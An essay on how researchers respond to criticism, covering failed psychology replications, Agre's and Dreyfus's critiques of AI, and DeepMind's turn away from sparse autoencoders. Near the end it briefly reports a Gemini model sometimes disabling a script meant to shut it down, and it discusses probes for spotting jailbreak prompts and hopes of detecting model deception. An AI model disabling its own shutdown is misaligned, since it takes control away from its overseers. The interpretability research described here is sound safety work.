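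Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared each paper that failed to replicate with its own earlier citation record. Predicted citations fell from 24.1 a year to 20.8, and the loss grew with time. Their sample was the largest, and the 14 per cent decline they found is not far from von Hippel's estimate of 5 to 9 per cent, which his smaller sample could not distinguish from zero. Together, the four studies most plausibly show a small, slow decline. Some of it may come from general changes in the field, such as growing distrust of small samples, rather than from the failed replications.

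The sharp fall in belief in McDiarmid's study is compatible with the very small change in citations. McDiarmid gave every participant a summary of the replication, while most people who cite an old paper may never have looked for a replication. An author may also cite a paper out of habit, to describe its method or to satisfy a reviewer. Citations measure how a whole field treats a finding, so they are weak evidence of whether the researchers who reported it have changed their minds.

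Hardwicke and colleagues found 45 articles that defended one of the findings that had failed to replicate with an explicit argument, usually that the replication had used different methods. Original authors helped write three of these articles, and past collaborators of the lead authors helped write nine. At least 33 came from people with neither connection. This suggests that a finding can survive without its original authors defending it out of pride, although the count misses articles from the year of each replication, when original authors are most likely to reply.

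*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a discredited result dropped sharply when its own authors acknowledged that new evidence overturned it. In two disputes in psychology, coauthors made opposite choices about whether to say this of their own research.

### Power posing

In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who held two expansive postures for a minute each had more testosterone, had less of the stress hormone cortisol and were more willing to take risks. The experiment had 42 participants. Cuddy gave a TED talk about power posing in 2012 that became one of the most watched of all time, and published a bestselling book, *Presence*, in 2015. That same year, Eva Ranehill and colleagues published an experiment with 200 participants in which people in expansive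 postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their willingness to take risks did not change.

In September 2016 Carney, the original paper's first author, posted a statement on her website saying she no longer believed the power posing effect was real. She called the data flimsy and said the team had checked the results while still recruiting participants, a practice that makes false positives more likely. She no longer studied or taught power posing, discouraged others from studying it, and had not discussed it in the media for more than five years.

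Cuddy disagreed. She replied that the key finding was that expansive postures make people feel more powerful, and that effects on hormones and behaviour were secondary. In 2018 she and two colleagues published an analysis of 55 studies. They argued that it showed clear evidence that posture has effects, especially on feelings.

Later evidence partly supports Cuddy. A 2017 journal issue that Carney helped to edit contained seven new experiments with plans registered in advance. Their pooled results showed that expansive postures made people report feeling more powerful, although the evidence was weaker among those who had never heard of power posing. Cuddy's defence is weakened by the fact that the 2010 paper had drawn attention for its findings on hormones and risk-taking, which were the ones that failed. Carney treated the failure as a critique of the whole research path, while Cuddy treated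 it as a correction that left the central idea intact.

The two also had somewhat different evidence. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) note in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* that authors often know things about a study that readers can't see, such as which analyses the team tried and dropped. Carney's statement made some of those details public for the first time. A co-author less involved in collecting the data could reasonably have been less alarmed by them, at least until then.

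### Ego depletion

*Ego depletion* is the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the classic 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests of the theory and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The replication, published in 2016, found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

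Baumeister and his long-standing collaborator Kathleen Vohs replied in "Misguided effort with elusive implications". They argued that the computer task in the replication did not require participants to override a habit, so it did not use up their self-control. They also said they had suggested other procedures, which the organisers rejected as unsuitable for computers. The objection has some merit, since the replication did not repeat the radish experiment. But the task came from a 2014 study that reported a sizeable depletion effect with 26 participants, and few people objected to the task then.

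Vohs then organised her own test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, in which each laboratory used one of two procedures. The results, published in 2021, showed an effect of 0.06. In the planned analysis, the data were four times as likely if depletion did not exist as if it had the modest size the team had expected. When the team included the participants they had planned to leave out, they found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.08. Another group found an effect of 0.10 across 12 laboratories. A tiny effect therefore remains possible, but it would be much smaller than the one in the early studies. Baumeister has continued to defend the theory, and in a 2024 review he and his co-authors described its replicability as well established.

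Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had studied ego depletion for nearly a decade, and his laboratory took part in Hagger's replication. In early 2016 he wrote in a blog post, "Reckoning with the past", that the effect might not exist. He said that the field had rewarded him for his work on ego depletion and that most of his speaking invitations came from that work. He also questioned much of what he had learned about his field, including some of his own earlier findings on other topics.

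### What differed between them

| Researcher | Stake in the idea | Years since doctorate in 2016 | Response to the failure | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney | First author of the 2010 paper | About 10 | Withdrew her belief | Stayed at Berkeley |
| Cuddy | Co-author; famous talk and book | About 10 | Defended the effect on feelings | Left Harvard's tenure track in 2017; writes and speaks |
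| Baumeister | Founder of the theory; co-author of the bestseller *Willpower* | Nearly 40 | Rejected the test; still defends the theory | Still publishes on self-control |
| Vohs | Close collaborator on the theory | About 15 | Rejected the test, then led a larger one | Stayed at Minnesota |
| Inzlicht | Nearly a decade of papers | About 15 | Publicly doubted the effect | Stayed at Toronto; studies self-control and effort |

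Career stage doesn't separate those who conceded from those who didn't. Carney and Cuddy had finished their doctorates at about the same time, and so had Vohs and Inzlicht. Public commitment distinguishes the two groups better, because Cuddy and Baumeister had both written popular books about their ideas and neither conceded. But the people most convinced by an idea are also the most likely to write a book about it, so their confidence could explain both the book and the defence.

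The researchers also differed in how much they stood to lose by conceding. In 2012, Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel had proposed that people do worse on a second task because their motivation and attention shift, not because they have run out of some resource. Inzlicht could therefore drop the standard theory and go on studying self-control. Carney had already moved to other topics. Baumeister would have had to give up the theory he was best known for. These differences can't show why any of the five acted as they did, and each of them also gave scientific reasons.

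Vohs disputed the first replication, but she then spent several years on a test that could have proved her wrong, and published the result when it went against the theory. A critic who had read only her 2016 reply would have misjudged how open she was to evidence.

These researchers' later careers provide little evidence on whether conceding helps a researcher's career. Carney and Inzlicht kept their posts after conceding, but Vohs kept hers too. Cuddy left Harvard after years of harsh public criticism, some of it personal, so the effect of her defence cannot be separated from the effect of the attacks.

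These disputes are well known partly because they were bitter, but most failed replications cause less conflict. When two researchers failed to reproduce Matthew Vess's finding on temperature and emotional attachment, the journal offered Vess space to respond. He declined and described their paper as "a fair and reasonable interpretation" of the evidence. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, who describe this case in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), think such reactions are more common than the well-known disputes suggest.

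### Losing confidence in private

Carney's statement prompted Rohrer and colleagues to start the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to say publicly that they no longer believed one of their own published findings. Authors had to take responsibility for the error, and those who had lost confidence only because other people's replications had failed did not qualify. The project's web page had about 4,700 views and the response on social media was overwhelmingly positive, but the team received only 13 statements, seven of them after it had posted a first draft of its paper.

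The statements are unusually frank. Tal Yarkoni called most of the conclusions of his own 2005 brain-imaging paper "absurd on their face". Simine Vazire admitted that in a paper cited 740 times, she had picked out the results that best fitted a story she made up after seeing the data. Julia Strand found that a timer in her program had slowed one group's responses and produced the whole effect. Seven of the 13 admitted to some form of *p-hacking*, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that work. Several added that they had not understood the problem at the time.

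Some of these researchers changed their minds in response to outside criticism. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. When Uri Simonsohn reanalysed a larger version of their data, the effect vanished. They wrote up the correction with him, much as opponents design a study together in an adversarial collaboration. In another case, a colleague who had wanted to use Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine's data for a workshop noticed a fault in their analysis of make-up and hormones. Jones and DeBruine agreed within days, and they asked the journal to retract the paper.

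An anonymous survey by the same team suggests that many more researchers have such doubts. Of 316 scientists, 44 per cent (139) had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17 per cent of those (about 24) had made it public in any way. The survey spread through social media and mailing lists for people interested in research methods, so scientists in general may be less self-critical than these figures imply.

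Those who had kept quiet could give more than one reason. Sixty-eight per cent weren't sure enough to speak up, and 46 per cent thought it unnecessary because the paper had attracted little attention. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. Only 24 per cent mentioned how others would see them. People may understate that last concern even when they answer anonymously, but the first two reasons are often sensible, because a researcher with a vague doubt about a little-known paper may do more good by getting on with new work.

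### Does admitting error damage a reputation?

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, a third of them tenured, to imagine that a large replication of a finding had failed. Some imagined that the finding was one of their own that they were proud of, and rated what other scientists would think of them. Others imagined that it was someone else's prominent finding, and rated what they would think of that person. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst reputation, the first group expected a score of 2.87 for themselves, while the second group gave the other scientist 2.24.

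Within each group, the author either admitted on social media to having probably been wrong or insisted that the effect was real. Those who judged someone else rated the harm at 2.09 when the author admitted error and 2.38 when the author did not. Those who imagined themselves as the author expected admission to make almost no difference (2.85 and 2.90). Scientists therefore seem to overestimate the harm from a failed replication and to overlook a small benefit of admitting error.

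The "overestimate" may not be a true one, because the study compared what people thought others would do with what they said they would do themselves, and they may have flattered themselves. Someone who says in a survey that they admire honesty might still not hire the honest candidate. Recruiting through Twitter also probably attracted supporters of replication.

Ebersole and colleagues found much the same with 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 psychology researchers. They told participants about a researcher who had published an interesting result, and varied what happened next. A failed replication lowered people's opinion of the researcher's ability and ethics somewhat, and more so if the researcher criticised the replication. If the researcher agreed that the original result might be wrong, or ran a new study to find out why the results differed, people's opinion rose above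 its starting level. The general public gave its lowest ratings to a researcher who published an interesting result and then moved on to other questions. The psychologists judged moving on less harshly, perhaps because they knew how common it is.

A failed replication by itself still did some harm in these surveys, which *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) cites as a sign that researchers' fears may be partly justified. The surveys also gave no details about the researcher, so they did not distinguish between admitting one mistake in a long career and admitting that the finding behind a job offer, a book and a dozen doctoral theses was false.

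Ebersole and colleagues asked psychologists to compare a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. By wide margins, the psychologists rated the first as the better and more ethical scientist but thought the second was more likely to get and keep a job. A young researcher who believes both things can expect colleagues to respect an admission of error and still worry that it could hurt their chances of another contract.

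In *Opening the black box of article retractions* (2024), some researchers who had retracted their own papers over data-handling errors said that colleagues had encouraged them and that the journal had been understanding. Others said that colleagues had called them self-saboteurs, and some had sworn never to ask for a retraction again. One now tells students never to admit errors or question conclusions.

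## Why can technical training make outside criticism hard to hear?

The psychologists who argued over power posing and ego depletion used the same methods, so they all understood what a complaint about a small sample meant. Critics from outside a field don't have this shared background, and a researcher may dismiss their criticism without reaching even the first level of uptake, which is understanding a critique well enough to restate it.

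Philip Agre gave an unusually detailed account of this problem in a book chapter about his attempts to reform AI (Agre, 1997). The chapter describes how he became a social scientist after doing research at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he earned a doctorate in computer science in 1988. It is one man's memory of a field he had left, and he warned that his telling made the story sound simpler than it had been. He also knew of few similar accounts, and technically trained people who read the critics and remained unconvinced have little reason to write one.

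### Reading philosophy as a specification

When Agre was a student, most AI researchers wrote programs that applied rules to symbols. A typical program held a model of its surroundings, searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal, and then carried them out. Researchers called this planning.

By his own account, Agre arrived at MIT knowing little beyond mathematics and computers. He repeatedly failed to find an original thesis topic. When he studied how a program might learn a concept from examples, he kept coming back to an idea that others had already worked out, and he could see no other way to think about the problem. In that idea, all possible definitions of a concept form a lattice, a mathematical structure that orders them from narrow to broad, and a program learns by moving through it.

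Books from other fields didn't help, because he read them all as descriptions of how a mechanism works. In one of them, *Being and Time*, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that a carpenter at work experiences a hammer as something for driving in nails rather than as an object with properties, and may notice its weight only when it is too heavy. A reader who treats this as a specification will ask what data structure stores the hammer's purpose and what event triggers the noticing. The book doesn't answer these questions, so the reader concludes that it is vague or mystical.

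Agre gradually overcame this. For a couple of years he filled notebooks with detailed accounts of his daily routines, using a method he had developed with a fellow student, David Chapman. He named things that recurred, such as "hassles" for small repeated troubles like cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit, and then noticed more of them. He came to think that AI should start from people's routine dealings with familiar surroundings, rather than from problem-solving inside the head. He could explain this only to a few friends, so he looked for words for it among critics of AI, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who led him to Heidegger.

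At first Agre found these texts impenetrable. Then, for reasons he could not recall, it occurred to him to stop translating them and learn their language on its own terms. His second breakthrough came from a book by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who suggested that two opposing schools of thought may belong to a single system with a shared history. Agre thought he could follow the book because its abstract, structural style resembled technical thinking.

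By this account, he changed his mind because his own observations gave him a reason to persevere with the critics' books and one of those books happened to suit the way he thought, not because a critic made a better argument. Most researchers who are busy with a thesis or a grant will have neither that reason nor a book that suits them.

### "What's your alternative?"

When Agre took his ideas back to his colleagues, they told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's, and then everybody would believe him. Agre came to think this reply was wrong for several reasons, even though it sounds fair.

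Agre argued that many useful criticisms will never appear if every paper has to end with a new working system. He also argued that AI researchers switched between science and engineering. They made claims about knowledge and learning, which other scientists would normally be free to challenge with evidence, but they often answered such challenges as engineers, for whom the only question is whether a system works. Agre often heard people say outright that one should not criticise other people's work. The only acceptable criticism was that one's own system performed better on a given problem.

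His subtlest reason was that AI researchers used the word "plan" in two senses. An influential 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram defined a plan as, roughly, any hierarchical process that controls the order in which someone does things. AI researchers usually meant something much narrower, a structure of symbols that works like a computer program. If a critic said that people don't run such programs in their heads, researchers took this as a denial that human behaviour had any order at all. If the critic built a program without that structure, researchers could use the broad definition to say that it was planning too.

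Programmers' freedom to name things adds to the confusion. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, points out that the names in source code do not affect how the compiled program runs. A routine called "reason" behaves exactly as it would if it were called "routine 12". Blackwell worked as an AI engineer at about the time Agre was at MIT, and he counts his younger self among the engineers who knew too little philosophy.

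### RA, Pengi and four obstacles

Agre and Chapman did try to build an alternative. Agre's program, RA, moved blocks around in a simulated world. Instead of making a plan and then carrying it out, it reasoned through its situation afresh as quickly as it could. Chapman wrote Pengi, with some help from Agre, to control a cartoon penguin in a video game. It improvised in a similar way but had a more realistic model of vision. Looking back, Agre listed four obstacles to creating an alternative, and the two programs illustrate them:

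1. It is hard to notice all the assumptions behind existing practice. Both programs viewed their worlds from above, as diagrams in AI papers usually did. Agre recognised this as a problem only after several years.
2. It is hard to turn an intuition into a new technical method. Agre's intuition was that people rely on stable surroundings to keep track of things. But Pengi's game was partly random and Pengi had no real body or location, so it had to follow individual objects across the screen.
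3. It is hard to stop other people from describing a new method as nothing new. Researchers could say that Pengi had knowledge and executed plans, whatever its makers called it.
4. It is hard to use a new method without borrowing old ones, which may distort it. RA ran in a standard test world where each block had its name written on it, so the program never had to work out which block a symbol referred to.

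Agre thought both programs had introduced useful techniques, but he conceded his colleagues' point that they were technically incremental. Dreyfus, who had inspired some of this work, objected in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that the programmer had still decided in advance which features of the situation could matter. Masis (2014) goes further in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, arguing that nobody can program Heidegger's account of human existence without reducing it to a mechanism. If that is right, no working program could express the critique, and it would be hard to say what an AI researcher should do about it.

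### Who paid for the dissent

Agre became a dissenter even though military-linked funders supported him, which suggests that money alone does not explain whether researchers can hear criticism. A fellowship from the Fannie and John Hertz Foundation, which existed to support military research, paid for the first five years of his graduate education. The fellowship programme was run largely by scientists connected with US nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes. They made the fellows sit through lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, but they knowingly gave fellowships to several opponents of militarism. Agre wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". The foundation and later ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid him a decent salary through many months of reading philosophy and literary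 theory.

Researchers cited the Pengi paper extensively, and Agre thought this was partly because the Pentagon had begun to want autonomous battlefield robots, which would have to cope with unpredictable surroundings. He wondered whether people in his laboratory had tolerated him because they sensed this change coming, but concluded that he couldn't know. Those who cited Pengi in work on robots took up a technique from it and could ignore the argument Agre cared about most, that AI had misunderstood human activity.

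### Dreyfus's reception

Dreyfus began as a complete outsider. Brey (2001) describes how Dreyfus, as a young philosopher at MIT in the early 1960s, taught theories of knowledge and perception to students who told him that computers had made those theories obsolete. He then wrote a paper called "Alchemy and AI" for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic and delayed publishing the paper, but eventually decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to withhold it.

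The mathematician Seymour Papert replied on behalf of the MIT researchers in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He called Dreyfus's discussion irresponsible and his facts "almost always wrong", and compared his conclusions to those of a maiden aunt. He also reported with some pleasure that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers on the limits of computers was in press. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who had been a student at MIT, later recalled that for twenty years the atmosphere in the laboratory had been "overtly hostile" to what Dreyfus's work implied.

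Agre suggested that AI researchers reacted harshly to critics because they had no concept of assumptions that people pass on without noticing. To someone without that concept, any deep criticism sounds like an accusation of bad faith. That may explain some of the anger, but Papert also complained of explicit accusations. Dreyfus had accused the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and others of making misleading claims of success.

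Papert's memo contained serious points as well as insults. He argued that Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a list only by checking every entry, and then drew conclusions about all possible computers. When one method failed, Dreyfus took the problem to be unsolvable. Technical training helps a reader spot these mistakes. Papert also granted that students of robotics might find it valuable to read Maurice Merleau-Ponty, one of the philosophers Dreyfus relied on. Papert evidently understood some of the critique and still thought it was badly argued.

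### Winograd's change of direction

Terry Winograd was a critic of artificial intelligence whom nobody could dismiss as ignorant of programming. As a doctoral student at MIT in the late 1960s, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that could hold a simple conversation about a small world of blocks. SHRDLU made him a star, according to The Outline's *Artificial intelligence*, but during the 1970s he began to question the field's basic approach. In 1986 he and the Chilean philosopher Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which argued for a different foundation.

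Accounts of Winograd's reasons differ in emphasis. strategy+business' *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd* credits philosophy and practical experience of machines after he moved to California, and says his conclusions made him "something of an apostate". Colorado College's *Terry Winograd ’66* gives an explanation it attributes to Winograd himself, that computers should become better at working with people instead of replacing them. This is partly a change of aim, which someone could make while still believing that the original goal was achievable. Winograd had encountered Dreyfus's work by then, but neither account shows how much it influenced him.

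Leaving AI did not end his career. According to SSIR, a magazine about social innovation, he created Stanford's Human-Computer Interaction Group and taught and did research for 40 years. He was already well known, and his programming skills were useful in the new field, so he had less to lose by switching than most critics within AI.

But his move took a respected critic out of AI, and Agre later left as well. Because of this selection effect, the researchers who remained could become more united in their views without anyone having answered the critics. Dreyfus, by contrast, had done no AI research of his own, so researchers could tell one another that he didn't understand it.

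### Does a critic owe researchers an alternative?

AI researchers replied that a critique with no testable alternative gave them nothing to do. Papert wrote that knowing there were limits "somewhere" would have no bearing on research unless the critic could say where. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell, who believed that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, went further. Dreyfus quotes them as saying that the main evidence for their view was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses".

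Papert's point is a good one for a researcher deciding what to work on next. Switching makes sense only if the new path is sufficiently better than the old one, and the researcher can't judge that if a critic names no new path. Dreyfus's own history of the field supports Papert. When critics asked how the mind could work without symbols and rules, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart suggested that the brain might store something like holograms, an idea Dreyfus later admitted wasn't convincing. In the 1980s other researchers revived neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A two-volume work on them had 6,000 back orders on the day it went on sale in 1986, and frustrated AI researchers began to switch to the new approach. Twenty years of criticism had apparently persuaded few of them to leave before they had an alternative. The new approach was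 also inspired by brain science and owed little to philosophy.

Newell and Simon's claim is much weaker, since a lack of alternatives doesn't make a theory true. If a trial shows that a drug doesn't work, doctors should stop prescribing it even if they have nothing else to offer.

Requiring a new method to beat existing programs also favours whatever people have worked on longest. Suppose an established method solves 80 of 100 test problems after twenty years of improvement, and a new one solves 40 after a year. The new method loses, although it may be improving much faster. Frank Rosenblatt was already working on neural networks in the late 1950s, but they then received little attention for years. Anyone who had insisted in 1975 that neural networks outperform symbolic programs would have rejected the approach that now dominates AI. Researchers can't simply drop the test, though, because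 it would also have led them to reject many ideas that deserved rejection.

It is more reasonable to ask a critic to predict where the work will fail. Dreyfus did this to some extent. He expected the symbolic approach to stall, while Papert insisted that there was no stagnation. In the following decade, researchers who tried to write programs that could understand children's stories found that the programs lacked a four-year-old's common sense. However, Dreyfus describes his work from 1965 onwards as a "repeatedly revised attempt" to justify an intuition, so his reasons for the prediction changed while the prediction stayed the same.

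Papert was right to ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the machines of the 1960s had failed, a question he accused Dreyfus of never considering. Today's neural networks run on digital computers with far more capacity than that, and they can easily discuss a children's story. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* is therefore right to be sceptical of recent commentators who treat Dreyfus as vindicated. Dreyfus was largely right about one method but wrong to extend his argument to digital computers in general.

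### Critical technical practice

Agre's answer was *critical technical practice*, which means building technical systems while examining the assumptions in one's methods and language. He wrote that it requires a split identity, with one foot in "the craft work of design" and the other in critique.

Someone who thinks a project rests on a mistake about human beings should first work out what practical trouble that mistake would cause. If the trouble appears, the researchers treat it as a clue to which assumption needs to change, not as proof that AI has failed, and build again. If it doesn't appear, Agre suggested asking how the researchers had overlooked it, since notation or experimental design can hide a problem. He should have added that the critic may be wrong. Otherwise, the method would protect the critic's beliefs much as the broad definition of planning had protected those of Agre's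 colleagues.

Agre also advised critics not to invoke philosophy as an outside authority. He had tried to force Heidegger on people who didn't want to hear it, and thought he had caused a lot of bad feeling. He found it hardest to work constructively with researchers whose basic commitments seemed to him wildly mistaken. By 1997 he thought this work was probably no longer for him.

Others have followed it, mostly outside the field he wanted to change. Blackwell reports that researchers in human–computer interaction, who study how people use computers, have widely adopted critical technical practice. Winograd had also moved to that field, where researchers already had professional reasons to care about how people behave. Within AI, *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) mentions smaller efforts, including one to recover forgotten ideas from the history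 of machine learning. Blackwell concludes that "we may not have reformed AI research".

Masis thinks Agre's lasting contribution was to push technical people to reflect on the philosophy and history behind their work. Blackwell places the important divide between people who make things and people who criticise them, and doubts that it lies between the sciences and the humanities. Blackwell also suspects it may be unrealistic for one person to be both maker and critic. If Blackwell is right, a philosophy course for engineers would not be enough, and makers and critics would have to work together.

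### Do critiques reach AI researchers today?

Agre and Papert had at least read the critics, but many AI researchers today may never have come across the main arguments about their work. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those contacted, on what they knew of AI safety. One question was about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

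Even the corrected figure makes the gap look larger than it is. More than 40 per cent of the experts were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, an established tool in machine learning. And 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This means many of them accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

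The least concerned experts tended to know the fewest safety concepts, but the link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation could come from the sample's ten or so safety researchers, who would be expected to know the terms and to worry about the risks.

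Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. To test this idea, the survey had participants read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article about AI that did not mention any threat to human existence. They rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading, and their views barely changed. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Reading a short passage is also very different from spending years learning to read one's critics, as Agre did. Still, the result does not support the hope that researchers would agree with the critics simply by hearing their arguments.

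Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics may not hear much from one another either. Those in safety mostly study loss of control and other severe dangers, while those in ethics study present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the field labels at random.

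That separation is real but incomplete. By the study's classification, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects, which is hard to reconcile with such a high rate of separation. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of what researchers read. Papert studied Dreyfus's papers closely enough to write a long rebuttal, but a network of co-authors would show no connection between them.

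Roytburg and Miller also describe why each camp might discount the other. Critics of AI safety argue that its focus on speculative dangers takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers say that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to act on when designing or training a model. Agre's colleagues made a similar objection to him in the 1980s, with the same strengths and weaknesses. An engineer can reasonably ask which part of the system to change, but the lack of an answer so far doesn't mean that the system is fair.

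## Have AI safety researchers changed course when their agendas were criticised?

Some critics of AI safety research share the researchers' training and fear the same dangers, so the researchers can't dismiss them as outsiders. Two of the field's best-known research paths have drawn such criticism for years: interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and the mathematical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and MIRI have both changed direction, though not always for the reasons their critics gave.

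### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces lists of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite such a list in a more readable form. It turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. One common version of the training minimises

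‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for each entry in use. For one of Google's Gemma models, DeepMind trained SAEs that turn 3,584 activations into about 131,000 entries, or *latents*. Ideally, each latent responds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a researcher can tell what the model is representing by looking at which latents are active. Some researchers hoped for a complete inventory of a model's concepts, which they could then search for signs of deception.

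### Criticism and growth

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, published "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". He reviewed the ways interpretability might reduce the danger from AI and found nearly all of them weak. He argued that detecting a deceptive model by inspecting its internals was far out of reach, and that other methods would usually do the same job more easily. He also thought interpretability attracted too many of the newcomers to AI safety.

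Investment in SAEs then grew. In October 2023 Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" showed that an SAE could find readable features in a very small language model. By June 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog, Anthropic had extracted millions of such features from one of its Claude models and OpenAI had extracted 16 million from GPT-4. DeepMind's team also spent much of 2024 on SAEs. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

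Segerie's critique did not visibly slow the field. Researchers may have understood it and decided that the new results answered part of it. Anthropic had results to show, while Segerie could only argue that the methods would probably disappoint.

### DeepMind's test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day be good enough for ambitious tasks, SAEs should already make something possible that simpler tools did not. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even when the prompts included a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards).

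The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team expected that a probe limited to a few SAE latents would ignore accidental patterns in the examples, and would therefore cope better with unfamiliar prompts. It did worse:

| Probe | Fit to the training examples | Performance on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Good | Nearly perfect |
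| One SAE latent | Poor | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good | Distinctly worse |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when the team gave them activations rebuilt by the SAE, which suggests that the SAE had thrown away information the task needed. The SAEs did reveal that the harmful and harmless examples differed in their formatting, but the team thought it could probably have found that without them.

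A reader objected that the test was unfair because a probe that learns from labelled examples is the natural tool for a concept people can already define. An SAE might instead have found the model's own, slightly different concept of harm. The team had allowed for such explanations but still took the result as evidence that SAEs were the wrong tool for its practical goals.

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but said it would not have been enough to change their plans by itself. Other groups had reported similar failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), which two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote, reported that SAEs sometimes did best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In a post about this work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers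 say they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong rival method. They found this discouraging because, they wrote, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Researchers who want a method to succeed are tempted to stop looking for rivals as soon as it seems to be ahead, but this group kept looking and published the result.

DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority and said the field had probably invested too much in it. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would now start from a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. For example, to find out why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning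 and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Neel Nanda (2025), one of the field's founders, presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had already told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

### What persuaded the team

The team seems to have changed course mainly because its own experiments failed. Segerie had made his case before the team's year of SAE research, and it went ahead anyway. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" that AI systems are too complex to be reduced to mechanisms a person could follow, but their essay came out in May 2025, two months after the March decision.

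Critics closer to the team had more influence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks nine people by name for making its points earlier and influencing the team, and says there were probably many others. The nine do not include Segerie or Hendrycks. They do include Stephen Casper, who had argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers should show their tools beating alternatives on practical tasks. The post also credits Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, with "being right about many of these points well before we were". These critics may have mattered mainly by suggesting what to test, since the team could debate for a long time whether SAEs were promising but could not dispute that a probe had beaten them.

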